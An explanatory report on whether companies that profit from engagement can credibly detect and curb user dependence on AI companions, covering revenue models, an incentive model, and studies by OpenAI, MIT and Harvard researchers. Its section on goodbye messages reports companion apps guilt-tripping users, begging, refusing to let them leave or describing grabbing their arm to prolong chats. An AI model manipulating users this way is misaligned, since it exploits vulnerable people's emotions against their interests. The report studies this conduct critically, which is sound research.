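# Can Companies That Profit from Engagement Credibly Police Dependence on AI Companions?

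## AI companions, dependence and what credible policing requires

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for an ongoing personal relationship, such as a friendship or romance. Some companies build chatbots for this purpose, while others run general chatbots that some customers use this way. The provider is the company that runs the chatbot and earns revenue from it. Providers face growing pressure to notice and respond when a user comes to rely on a companion in a harmful way. But they can also make money from heavy use, which gives outsiders a reason to doubt that they will do this well.

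Makers of AI companions design them to sustain a long-term bond with the user rather than to finish a particular task, and companions answer with empathy where an ordinary AI assistant stays neutral, as De Freitas explains in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Users chat with a companion by text or voice, often after choosing its personality, and the software stores details from earlier conversations and brings them up again. Some companions also send the first message of the day.

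Luka launched Replika, one of the earliest AI companions, in 2017. Replika advertises more than 42 million users, but that figure counts registered accounts (Ellerton, *Are Chatbots Better Partners?*, 2026). De Freitas puts the number of active users at 2.5 million. Character.AI, where people talk to characters that they or other users have made, has about 12 million monthly users. They spend an average of about 120 minutes a day on it, according to a sworn declaration by its chief executive (Rijo, *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, 2026). Chai, a similar service, said in October 2026 that more than a million people used it daily, according to Simplify's *Chai Research*, a profile on a jobs website. Talkie had 11 million monthly users when Apple removed it from the App Store in November 2026, after reports that its characters had sent sexual messages to children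 (Sorace, *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store*, 2026).

General chatbots reach far more people than companion apps. OpenAI's ChatGPT had close to a billion weekly users in 2026, according to company information reported in Palazzolo and Woo's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Active Users Seven Months After Target*. Only some of them use it as a companion. In a UK survey of 750 people, nearly one in 20 said they relied on AI for emotional support, and one in 50 had chosen time with an AI companion over time with a real person, according to the Bennett School's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn’t noticed* (2025). If one in a hundred ChatGPT users treated it as a companion, that would be about ten million people, nearly as many as Character.AI's entire monthly audience.

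The distinction between general chatbots and dedicated companion apps has also blurred. xAI, which develops the general chatbot Grok, gave paying subscribers a set of animated companion characters, including a sexualised anime girl called Ani who greeted the user as "my favorite person". *Counterfeit Companionship*, a report by the American consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, describes Ani alongside the dedicated apps. It also recounts how users who had grown attached to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, protested when OpenAI replaced it in August 2025. OpenAI later restored the model for those who paid.

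Dedicated companion apps seem to produce stronger bonds than general chatbots. De Freitas describes a survey in which Replika users rated their companion as closer to them than anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users rated ChatGPT below every human relationship. But in *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 110 people who already had AI companions to chat once a week with a generic chatbot, and by the third week, participants had begun to see it more as they saw their own companions. People without an AI companion might have reacted differently.

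### Attachment and dependence

Attachment is an emotional bond with the chatbot and may be harmless. Dependence is reliance on the chatbot that the user cannot cut back, or that harms their relationships or wellbeing or keeps them from meeting their obligations. An invented user, Ruth, illustrates the difference.

Ruth is 41 and has moved to a new city after a divorce. In January she installs a companion app and chats with it for twenty minutes before bed. By February she is telling it things she tells nobody else, and she feels calmer afterwards. In March an update changes its tone for a week, and she is miserable until the old one returns. She also uses it that month to rehearse a difficult phone call to her brother, and the call goes well.

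All of this is attachment. Attachment theory began as an account of the bond between infants and their caregivers, and psychologists later extended it to adults. Attachment has four established markers, and De Freitas finds some evidence of each among companion users: they keep the companion close, suffer when they lose it, turn to it for comfort, and draw confidence from it in the rest of their lives. Ruth has shown all four by March, without anything having gone wrong.

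In May Ruth is talking to the companion for two hours a night and has stopped answering colleagues who invite her out. In June she is sleeping four hours, misses two shifts and gets a warning from her employer. She sets herself a limit of half an hour, breaks it on the third night, deletes the app and reinstalls it the next day. By now she is dependent, though no single evening marks the change. Her hours alone would not reveal it, because even at her worst she would look like an ordinary customer on Character.AI, where the average is about two hours a day.

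The provider also couldn't look up the point at which she became dependent, because clinicians have no agreed definition of dependence on a chatbot, and researchers borrow terms from different places. Hwang and colleagues use measures from addiction research: salience (the activity dominates a person's thinking and behaviour), tolerance (the person needs more of it for the same effect) and withdrawal (stopping or cutting down feels bad). De Freitas instead describes dysfunctional attachment, in which unreliable support leaves people anxious about a relationship and craving reassurance. Public Citizen mentions the term "digital attachment disorder", which MIT researchers suggested.

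These vocabularies can lead to opposite readings of the same behaviour. An addiction researcher would call Ruth's bad week in March withdrawal and treat it as a symptom, while an attachment theorist would call it separation distress, which any close bond produces. Missing a drink is a warning sign in a way that missing a friend isn't, and companion users report something in between. In a survey that De Freitas describes, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they used, and expected to mourn only a pet more.

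A definition that covered all attachment would include people whom the product helps. "He taught me to give and accept love again," one user wrote of her Replika companion, in a testimonial that Ellerton quotes. Replika chose that testimonial for its own website, so it is weak evidence by itself. Better evidence comes from experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger did, and better than watching YouTube. The relief recurred over a week of daily use but did not build up from one session to the next. In a survey of about 1,000 students who used Replika, 3% credited it with halting suicidal thoughts. In another experiment, however, daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot, although the human pairs had first met briefly in person.

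Replika's chief executive, Klochko (2026), goes well beyond this in *AI isn’t the problem, it just forgot real life*, writing that Replika "doesn't replace human connection. It deepens it." He supports this with remarks from individual users in two published studies. De Freitas, who is broadly sympathetic to companions, thinks the evidence that they improve the rest of a user's life is the most tentative of all.

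The evidence of harm is also incomplete. OpenAI and MIT followed nearly 1,000 people for four weeks, and those who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and showed more emotional dependence, but lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more. De Freitas points out that the two strongest studies on whether companions displace human company both lack a comparison group that used no AI. One is a four-week trial and the other a twelve-month panel. So a provider that tries to curb dependence has to find the people it is harming without a settled definition of the harm, among many others who may benefit from the product.

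### The job and how to judge it

The job has three steps. The provider must identify the dependent user, act, and then check whether the action worked.

To identify Ruth as a customer at risk, a company would have to notice more than the hours she spends with her companion. Her sessions now run past three in the morning, and she has probably told the companion about the missed shifts. Either could serve as a marker of harm, a recorded behaviour that a company takes as a sign that a customer may be in trouble. A provider can close its service to everyone under 18, but Ruth is an adult using a legal product, so somebody has to judge her case individually.

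A provider that acts can do anything from reminding Ruth to take a break to closing her account. Stronger measures are not always safer. When Replika removed erotic roleplay from its app, users' Reddit posts showed more sadness and more language that suggested poor mental health, and De Freitas reports that the reaction was stronger than the one to OpenAI's model change. Cutting Ruth off overnight might harm her more than leaving her alone.

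Checking is the step a provider can most easily skip. Suppose Ruth's use drops to half an hour a day after a warning. She may have recovered, or she may have moved to a rival app, and the provider's records would look the same either way. To find out, the provider would have to ask her about her sleep and her job some weeks later, or let a researcher ask.

Self-policing is a provider's own detection and curbing of dependence among its users. It is credible if outsiders have good reason to believe that it will happen even when it costs the provider revenue. That comes down to three questions:

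1. Can the provider detect dependence?
2. Will it act when acting costs revenue?
3. Can an outsider verify both?

A provider has to pass on all three. One that detects dependence well but is unwilling to lose Ruth's subscription would not help her. One that wants to help but cannot tell Ruth in March from Ruth in June would pester contented users and miss the others. The question about revenue also rules out much of the evidence that is easy to produce. A break reminder that everyone dismisses doesn't reduce revenue, so it doesn't show what the provider would do if helping users meant losing money.

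Verification is harder than it may look next to the other two, because outsiders have had trouble learning even how many people use these products. De Freitas gives Character.AI 28 million active users and Public Citizen gives it 20 million. The chief executive's figure of 12 million became public only because the company had gone bankrupt and he had to make a declaration to the court. Some of the difference may be a real decline. Chai reported more than a million daily users in January 2025, claimed 2 million in another statement about the same year, and was back to "over a million" by October 2026. When even the number of users is this uncertain, outsiders have little hope of learning how many are dependent, or what the company did for them, unless someone compels or persuades the provider to open its records.

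### The case for providers and the case against

Providers have a record of every message, whereas Ruth's doctor doesn't know that she talks to a chatbot until three in the morning, and her brother may not either. Having an outside body police dependence could mean giving it some of the most intimate records a person produces, and many users would hate that more than the dependence itself.

Providers can also change the product for everyone at once. OpenAI withdrew a model and then brought it back. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for users under 18 over several months from October 2025. A regulator that wanted either change would have needed a rule, a consultation and probably a court case. A provider can also adjust its response to each person, whereas a law tends to set the same limit for Ruth as for a contented user.

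Providers also have reputations to protect. A companion app depends on its users' trust, and Replika describes its product as a complement to real relationships and not a replacement, a promise that would be hard to sustain if a series of users came to serious harm. Apple's removal of Talkie showed how quickly a scandal can cut a provider off from customers. Character.AI announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it had filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, blaming "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", and Rijo reports that lawsuits and regulators had scared investors away. On this view, a provider that thinks even a few years ahead will police dependence out of self-interest.

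Providers nevertheless have a conflict of interest, because they gain from the behaviour they are supposed to curb. The best evidence comes from the website of one provider, Chai. According to its timeline of technical progress, Chai tuned its model in May 2023 to "decrease the probability a chat session ends", and a month later used 100 million signals from users partly to make sessions longer. In December 2025 it installed larger models, and screen time and revenue both rose by 25%. Chai was therefore working to lengthen sessions that a team policing dependence would sometimes need to cut short. This does not prove that its users are dependent, since people also stay longer with a product they enjoy.

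Other companion apps have made it harder to leave. Researchers at Harvard Business School examined 1,200 goodbyes on six of them, and Public Citizen reports that the apps responded with emotional manipulation 37.4% of the time, for instance by suggesting that the user was neglecting the companion. The argument from access therefore also counts against providers, because the records that would let a provider spot Ruth in June would also let it work out what keeps her talking.

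Reputation is also a weaker safeguard than it first appears, because it disciplines a company only for harm that outsiders can see, and only while the company expects to be around to suffer the consequences. A firm called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for Character.AI with a bid of more than $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). If the court approves the sale after hearings on 7 and 8 December, the firm will receive adult users' chat histories along with the platform. It has promised to maintain safety standards, but it has no established reputation with those users to lose.

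British gambling operators have long had a similar duty towards customers who lose control, and a similar conflict of interest. Public Citizen concludes that companion providers have a strong incentive to exploit problematic overuse when they ought to reduce it. But Character.AI's users averaged two hours a day and it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month, partly because it had to pay for the computing power used by every message. The strength of the incentive therefore depends on how a provider makes money from the time users spend.

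## How revenue depends on attached users

Providers make money from AI companions mainly by charging subscriptions, showing advertisements, selling extras inside the app, or raising money from investors who expect the audience to grow. Many do several of these at once. Companion apps took in $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times as much as in the same quarter of 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026).

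De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, argue that advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases all reward a provider for keeping users engaged. That is probably right over the lifetime of a customer. But every message also uses computing power that the provider must pay for, and an extra hour of chat may bring in money immediately, months later when a user who would have cancelled decides to stay, or not at all.

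### What an extra hour is worth

A flat subscription brings in no extra revenue when a user chats for longer. Character.AI made most of its 2025 revenue from a plan costing $9.99 a month, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. Subscribers paid the same amount however long they chatted, while longer chats increased the company's computing costs.

Attachment still makes money for the provider because it delays cancellation. Suppose Ruth pays a flat fee. In March she costs very little to serve and would hate to leave. By June she chats for six times as long and costs about six times as much, but pays the same. Her dependence earns the provider something only if it keeps her subscribed in a month when she would otherwise have cancelled. It may well do that, since she deletes the app one day and is back the next. The ideal subscriber for the provider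 is therefore deeply attached but doesn't chat much. The flat fee gives the provider a reason to get Ruth to chat less, but also a reason not to help her leave.

Some subscriptions, however, have several price tiers. Contrary Research's *Artificial Influence* lists ChatGPT plans at $0, $8, $20 and $200 a month, so a person who outgrows one plan can move up to the next. Heavier use then raises revenue, though only in a few large steps.

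Advertising ties revenue much more closely to time spent, because the app can show more advertisements the longer someone stays. The extra time is profitable only if those advertisements earn more than the computing costs. Rijo reports that Character.AI started selling advertisements through several advertising networks in mid-2025 and signed a revised revenue-sharing deal with one large advertising company in March 2026.

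Advertising matters to ChatGPT mainly because so few people pay. Contrary Research puts the unpaid share of consumer AI use at 97%. If OpenAI earned money only from subscriptions, someone who confides in a free chatbot every night would cost it money and bring in none unless she later upgraded. With advertisements in her conversations, she brings in revenue every night. How much this encourages OpenAI to prolong conversations depends on what advertisers pay for. If they pay each time an advertisement appears, a long conversation is valuable whatever its subject. If they pay only when somebody buys something, a two-minute question about running shoes may bring in more than a three-hour conversation about a divorce, and the company has little reason to prolong the longer one.

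Revenue from in-app purchases depends less on how many hours a user spends with a companion than on how much she cares about it. The provider earns nothing from an extra hour unless she buys something, but it gets more chances to sell. De Freitas and colleagues quote a typical hook: "I took a selfie today...Do you want to see it?" If the picture costs money, this is a sales pitch, and it will work best on someone who feels close to the companion. A subscription limits what Ruth can spend in a month, but in-app purchases may not. If a small group of dependent users did most of the buying, much as heavy losers provide most gambling revenue, in-app purchases would be the most worrying source of income.

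A company that loses money on each session can still use growing user numbers and long sessions to attract investment. According to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026), Character.AI raised $150 million in 2023 at a valuation of $1 billion. Its subscriptions brought in about $0.6 million in January 2024, by Rijo's account, so investors had valued the company at roughly 140 times a year's subscription revenue at that rate. They were betting that its audience and technology would earn much more later. But investment can't cover such losses indefinitely, and $150 million would have covered only about eleven months of Character.AI's computing in 2024.

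### Goodbye messages that keep users talking

Companion users often say goodbye before they close the app, as they would to a person. De Freitas and colleagues found a farewell in 11.5% of conversations with Flourish, a wellbeing companion, and in 23% of those with Cleverbot, an older chatbot. The share rose with conversation length and passed half in very long conversations. A provider that tried to influence users as they said goodbye would therefore reach its most engaged users most often.

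The audit of goodbyes that Public Citizen cites is part of the same study and covered 200 replies from each of six popular apps. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, stood in for a real user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." Two people judged whether the app's reply was manipulative. The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI, 13.5% for Chai and zero for Flourish. The 37.4% that Public Citizen quotes is the average without Flourish, and including Flourish lowers it to 31%.

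About a third of the manipulative replies suggested the user was leaving too soon. A fifth implied the companion would suffer, and another fifth pressed the user to answer a question. Most of the rest either mentioned something the user would miss by leaving or described the companion physically stopping them, for example by grabbing their arm.

Providers may not have planned any of this. Users write many of Character.AI's characters, and a user may have intended a boyfriend character to be possessive. Chai had the lowest rate of the five, despite tuning its model for longer sessions. The rates also don't follow how the apps earned money, because Chai carried advertisements at the time, as PolyBuzz and Talkie did. De Freitas and colleagues do not determine whether the behaviour comes from training or from developers' instructions, but Flourish shows that a companion can let people leave.

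The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes, and all five manipulative replies kept them longer than the plain goodbye did.

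The most effective tactic was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." Participants sent an average of 3.6 more messages after it, compared with 0.23 after a plain goodbye. This comparison is the source of the widely quoted claim that manipulation raises use after goodbye by up to 14 times, which is a large multiple of a very small number. Participants also stayed for 98 seconds instead of 16, while the other four tactics added between 26 and 47 seconds.

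Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, while anger led people to send more messages under all five tactics, often to object. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations the researchers read, the person repeated that they wanted to go. Many were being polite, including one who offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST" when the companion had just refused to let them leave.

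The tactic worked even without an established bond. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" message worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. Fifteen minutes is too short to form an attachment like Ruth's, so the experiments can't show how she would respond. De Freitas and colleagues think guilt might work better on people in longer relationships.

In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a single goodbye exchange from an imaginary app and rated how they would react on a 100-point scale. Their intention to stop using the app averaged 46 after a neutral reply, 70 when the companion begged them not to leave and 74 when it grabbed them by the arm. Those two replies also made people more likely to warn others about the app and to think the company deserved to be sued. The "one more thing" message did not significantly raise any of these ratings. The tactic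 that held people longest therefore did the firm no measurable harm, though these were stated intentions about an app that nobody had used.

In the audit, only about 16% of manipulative replies to goodbyes offered users something to stay for, while about a third begged or used force. Providers that had carefully designed these replies for profit would have used such offers most, because they work best, so a deliberate and well-tested strategy looks unlikely. A provider could therefore receive fewer complaints and hold users for longer by dropping the replies that upset people and keeping the offers.

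Delaying a user's goodbye earns a company almost nothing directly. An advertiser would pay very little for 82 more seconds, and a subscription provider would pay for more computing without earning extra revenue. The tactics could matter much more if they changed whether people came back the next day or renewed, but the experiments didn't measure that.

### Character.AI's accounts

The chief executive's declaration to the bankruptcy court also shows where Character.AI's losses came from. Rijo reports the revenue, and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites 404 Media, which published Koebler's article, for the computing costs.

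| Per month | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | $13.8m | $10m | $7.0m (average, January to August) |
| Subscriptions | $0.6m (January) | not given | $2.8m (August) |
| Advertising | none | $0.5m (July) | $2.5m (August) |

Subscription and advertising revenue were both at their highest reported levels in August 2026, when total revenue peaked at $5.3 million. That would have covered only about three-quarters of the average monthly computing bill in 2026. Salaries and benefits cost about another $2.5 million a month. Even with August's revenue, the company would have been losing about $4 million a month before legal costs.

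Families have sued Character.AI, claiming that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using it, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Koebler reports that the company told the court that legal costs contributed to its failure, but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them. The bankruptcy therefore does not clearly show that the market punished a provider for harming its users.

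Most of the users the company lost money on probably paid nothing. With 12 million monthly users, August's revenue was about 44 cents per user, while computing cost about 58 cents. A $9.99 subscription covers the computing for about 17 average users. If every subscriber paid that price, $2.8 million would come from about 280,000 subscribers, or about 2% of users. A dependent user on a paid plan would almost certainly have been profitable, even at several hours a day, unless paying customers got a much more expensive model. App store commissions would reduce the profit but probably not eliminate it.

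Advertising earned some money from the other 98%. In July 2025 it covered about 5% of that year's average monthly computing bill, and by August 2026 it covered about 36% of the 2026 average. An extra hour of use by a free user therefore probably still lost money, but less than before. Character.AI had cut its computing costs by moving to cheaper chips and adapting openly available models instead of developing its own. A change in January 2026 halved the cost of producing each token, the small unit of text that a model generates, according to Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch*.

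High computing costs give a provider a reason to limit heavy use, but only while they remain high. If advertising revenue kept rising and computing costs kept falling, free users' extra hours would eventually become profitable. Sacra attributes part of Chai's success to smaller models that are cheaper to run, and puts Chai's revenue at about $40 million a year.

Character.AI also introduced in-app purchases in early 2026. Subscriptions and advertising account for all $5.3 million of its August revenue, so purchases were either too small to show up or counted in another category. The figures don't yet show whether dependent users would spend heavily on extras.

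The accounts are limited as evidence because the company was asking a court to approve a quick sale, which gave it some reason to stress its losses. The reported computing bill also doesn't separate the cost of answering users from that of training models, so an extra hour of use may have cost less than the average.

### When curbing dependence pays

A simple model brings these incentives together. A provider gains from curbing dependence only if

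M < pF + L + R

M is the margin the provider loses by acting, or the lost revenue minus the computing costs it saves. F is the penalty for failing to act, and p is the chance that a regulator catches the failure. L is the amount the provider can expect to save in lawsuits by acting, and R is the reputational damage it can expect to avoid. The right-hand side is the expected cost of doing nothing.

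The provider in this example and all its figures are invented. It has 10,000 users like Ruth in June, who each chat for 60 hours a month, and each hour costs 2 cents in computing. For comparison, Character.AI's average would be about 1 cent an hour if all its monthly users chatted for two hours every day, and higher if they chatted less. The provider can introduce a programme that cuts its 10,000 users' chatting to 10 hours a month each. If it does nothing, it has a 5% chance each year of a $500,000 fine, an expected penalty of $25,000. Expected lawsuits add $15,000 and reputational damage adds $10,000, so the expected cost of doing nothing is $50,000 a year.

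| How the provider earns | What users do | Yearly margin before | Yearly margin after | Change | Does acting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 monthly subscription | All stay | $1,056,000 | $1,176,000 | +$120,000 | Yes |
| $10 monthly subscription | A quarter cancel | $1,056,000 | $882,000 | −$174,000 | No |
| Advertising at 3 cents an hour | All stay | $72,000 | $12,000 | −$60,000 | No |
| Advertising at 1 cent an hour | All stay | −$72,000 | −$12,000 | +$60,000 | Yes |

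The subscription provider makes more money when people chat less, even without a regulator, as long as fewer than about one in ten cancel. If a quarter cancel, it loses nearly three times as much as the provider that earns 3 cents an hour from advertising. The provider may lose more subscribers if the programme works better, since someone who realises that an app has made her lose sleep and nearly lose her job may well want to get rid of it.

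Stronger enforcement could change both decisions, but the subscription provider's would take more. With the fine still at $500,000, the advertising provider would act once the chance of getting caught rose above 7%. The subscription provider that expected to lose a quarter of these users would act only if that chance rose to about 30%, or if the fine rose to about $3 million with the chance still at 5%. Each dependent subscriber is worth far more than someone who only sees advertisements, so subscriptions may not be safer even though they don't reward each extra hour of use.

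The example also suggests which measures would be good evidence that a provider is willing to lose money. A time limit proves little if the provider charges a flat fee, because the limit reduces computing costs and most users may keep paying. Offering a struggling user an easy way to cancel would be more convincing. A time limit that users can't dismiss would also be convincing if the provider's advertising is profitable, since the provider would lose revenue every night. If advertising doesn't cover computing costs, the same limit saves the provider money and proves very little.

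The example leaves out several things that would make acting less attractive to a real provider. It would have to pay staff to run the programme, and it would annoy some contented users it had wrongly identified as dependent. Investors might also value a company less if its usage was falling, even if its margin had improved.

The threat of a fine, like concern for reputation, weakens when a company is close to failure, because a regulator can't collect money the company doesn't have. An expected penalty of $25,000 a year would hardly have mattered next to Character.AI's monthly losses.

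The example also assumes that the provider already knows which 10,000 of its users are dependent.

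## How providers measure dependence

Providers have to infer which users are dependent from how long people chat, what they write, how they answer questions about themselves, and how all of this changes over months. None of these signals is reliable alone.

### Signals of dependence

Time spent using a chatbot is the easiest signal to collect because providers already record it, but it is a poor way to tell dependence from enthusiasm. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) compared questionnaires about AI dependence with young adults' own accounts of their behaviour. Measures based on time were among those that matched these accounts badly. Questions about reliance, such as whether people always needed a chatbot to be available, matched better.

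The time of day someone chats, such as past three in the morning, may be a better sign of dependence than the total time they spend chatting. British gambling operators look for similar markers of harm in their customers' records. But a nurse who works nights might chat at three in the morning and be well.

Messages give more direct evidence of harm, because people tell a companion about the missed shift or the failed attempt to cut down. No company could pay people to read them all, and most users would object if it did, so providers use software. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) describes 25 classifiers that OpenAI built with researchers at MIT. Each uses a language model to answer a question about a conversation, such as whether the chatbot called the user by a pet name. Five broad classifiers first screen for loneliness, vulnerability,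 low self-esteem, problematic use and possible dependence. The other 20 look for narrower signs, such as affectionate language, and run only if a related broad classifier has flagged the conversation. This keeps costs down, but the narrower classifiers never check conversations that the broad ones miss.

The method can also overstate dependence in long conversations, because in its standard version one positive message is enough to mark the whole conversation. If the software wrongly flagged 1% of messages, it would wrongly flag about 10% of conversations with ten messages and 87% of those with 200. Phang and colleagues recognised this bias and ran a separate analysis to adjust for it. They had checked the classifiers on only a small set of examples, and they treat the results as a description of how groups behave. A provider that wants to help a particular user, such as Ruth, needs results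 that are accurate for that person.

Dependence is also harder to measure on companion apps because some conversations are fiction. A user who types "I cannot live without you" may be speaking as a character in a story. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 155 transcripts that users of Character.AI and Replika had donated to an earlier study, and discarded 41 of them by hand because they contained only storytelling.

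Providers can use questionnaires to ask about things they can't see, such as sleep and friendships. One common scale measures emotional dependence through distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot. Ruth would have scored highly on it in her bad week in March, even though nothing had gone wrong in the rest of her life. Scales of problematic use cover compulsion and its consequences, so they would distinguish March from June more clearly. Both kinds of scale depend on honest answers, and someone who is hiding a problem from her brother may also hide it from an app.

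Tracking change over months compares each user's current use with her own earlier use. An increase from twenty minutes to two hours is more worrying than a steady two hours. Shi, Fang and colleagues argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) that this matters especially for general chatbots, because people often start with ordinary tasks and drift into using them for emotional support. For example, someone might ask for help with a tense email, complain about the colleague it is addressed to, and find the reply comforting.

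To use this signal, a provider has to keep and connect a long record of a person's behaviour, which reduces that person's privacy. The provider also has no baseline from before the dependence began for anyone who arrives already dependent on a rival app. A sharp rise in use may also follow a bereavement, in which case the companion could be a source of comfort rather than the cause of the person's distress.

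### The OpenAI and MIT study

OpenAI first studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT in the autumn of 2024, when its safety researchers joined a team at MIT, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The study combined an analysis of real ChatGPT users with a month-long experiment.

The analysis focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, because the researchers expected speech to provoke more emotional use. They compared a random sample of voice users with heavy users, defined as anyone who had ranked among the top 1,000 by voice messages on any day. Software classified more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content.

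The researchers also received 4,076 answers to a survey, 1,743 of them from heavy users. The two groups differed much less here. Heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of either group did, and they were slightly more upset by changes to its voice or personality. The survey may have missed the people who mattered most, because users could ignore it and because it appeared only on the ChatGPT website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones.

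*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 981 adults were asked to chat with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Participants filled in questionnaires on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use of the chatbot.

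People who chatted for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent and reported more problematic use, even after the researchers accounted for each person's scores at the start. In both parts of the study, the heaviest tenth of users showed more signs of emotional dependence and had less contact with other people.

This doesn't establish that long chats caused the harm, because the researchers assigned the voice and the topic but participants chose how long to talk. Accounting for starting scores removes only part of the problem. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week would probably have become lonelier and chatted more, even if the chatbot had done her no harm. Average loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the month, but everyone used a chatbot. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

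Hardly anyone in the experiment used the chatbot much, which is a bigger limitation for judging companions. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes, under a quarter of the average on Character.AI. More than 70% had never used a companion app. The results are a reason to watch heavy users, but providers can't use them to determine at what point two or three hours a day becomes dangerous.

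The evidence of cause is better for conversation topics, because the researchers assigned those at random. Before and after the month, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Shi and colleagues report that among people who had discussed personal topics for five minutes a day, the preference for humans fell by 10.3% and the preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who had discussed impersonal topics, neither preference changed much. These are stated preferences, and people may not act on them.

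On the dependence questionnaire, however, people in the same experiment who were given personal topics scored slightly lower on emotional dependence than those who could talk about anything, for a given amount of use. The difference faded among heavier users. By choosing which result to publish, a provider could have reported either that personal conversations draw people away from human support or that they slightly reduce dependence. OpenAI and MIT published the questionnaire results, including the unwelcome ones about heavy use.

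### The estimate of 0.15%

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment". Platformer calculated in *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* that this amounts to 1.2 million people, based on more than 800 million weekly users.

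To produce the estimate, OpenAI wrote a detailed guide that separates healthy use from worrying patterns, had outside experts review its definitions, and looked for those patterns in real conversations. The guide's main example is an exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. This is close to dependence, though OpenAI calls the result attachment. But the company counted possible signs in conversations and did not examine any users, so it would miss someone who neglects her job and never mentions it, and might count someone who writes a passionate message and then goes out with friends.

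OpenAI also estimated that 0.03% of messages show these signs, a fifth of the figure for users. If affected users sent as many messages as everybody else, about one in five of their messages would show signs of attachment. If they sent five times as many, which seems more likely, it would be one in 25. At that rate, someone who read a few of their messages at random would probably see no signs of attachment.

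The figure is weekly, so the number of people affected over a year, and for how long, depends on how much the group changes from week to week. If the same 1.2 million people showed these signs every week, they would have a lasting problem. If most of them were new each week, far more people would be affected over a year, but many of them only briefly. OpenAI has the records to distinguish these cases but did not report which is closer to the truth.

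OpenAI warned that the estimate might change substantially as its methods improved and later figures might not be comparable. Platformer hoped that new data within six months to a year would show whether changes to the model had reduced the harm. Thirteen months later, OpenAI does not appear to have published a new estimate. With nearly a billion weekly users, the old rate would mean about 1.5 million people, but the rate could have halved or doubled since then without outsiders knowing.

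### The emotional reliance test

OpenAI tests whether its models' replies follow its rules on unhealthy emotional dependence. It first published results in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), one of the safety reports that accompany its models, and has continued to publish them. The tested model replies to a difficult conversation, and another model judges whether the reply breaks the rules. For ChatGPT's default model, the share of replies that passed rose from 50.7% in the August 2025 version to 97.6% after an October update.

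This test measures the chatbot's behavior. No users take part, so it can't measure how many are dependent. A user could depend on a chatbot that never broke a rule. She might chat until three every morning with one that kindly suggested, each night, that she call a friend. The test is still useful, because a chatbot that encourages users to drop their friends is more dangerous than one that doesn't.

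The test may also overstate the size of the improvement. OpenAI built it around cases that its existing models were handling badly, and says the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. A new model that was no better overall but made different mistakes would still have scored higher. OpenAI's other measures of the same update showed smaller improvements. It estimated that bad replies about emotional reliance fell by about 80% in real use. When clinicians compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations, they found 42% fewer undesirable answers. Clinicians judging replies across OpenAI's mental health categories agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so there is also dispute about what counts as a good reply.

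In *GPT 5.5*, the commentator thezvi makes a more basic objection, that OpenAI checks whether a reply violated its policy when the important question is whether it helped or harmed the user. A reply can follow every rule and still be useless to someone in trouble. But helpfulness is much harder to grade, since it may depend on what the person does afterward.

OpenAI has since made the test more realistic. Its *Update on mental health related work* announced evaluations that simulate long conversations. The simulated user responds to whatever the chatbot writes, so each conversation can go in a different direction, and the score covers all of the chatbot's messages instead of only the last. This can expose a model that starts out sensibly and becomes clingy after an hour.

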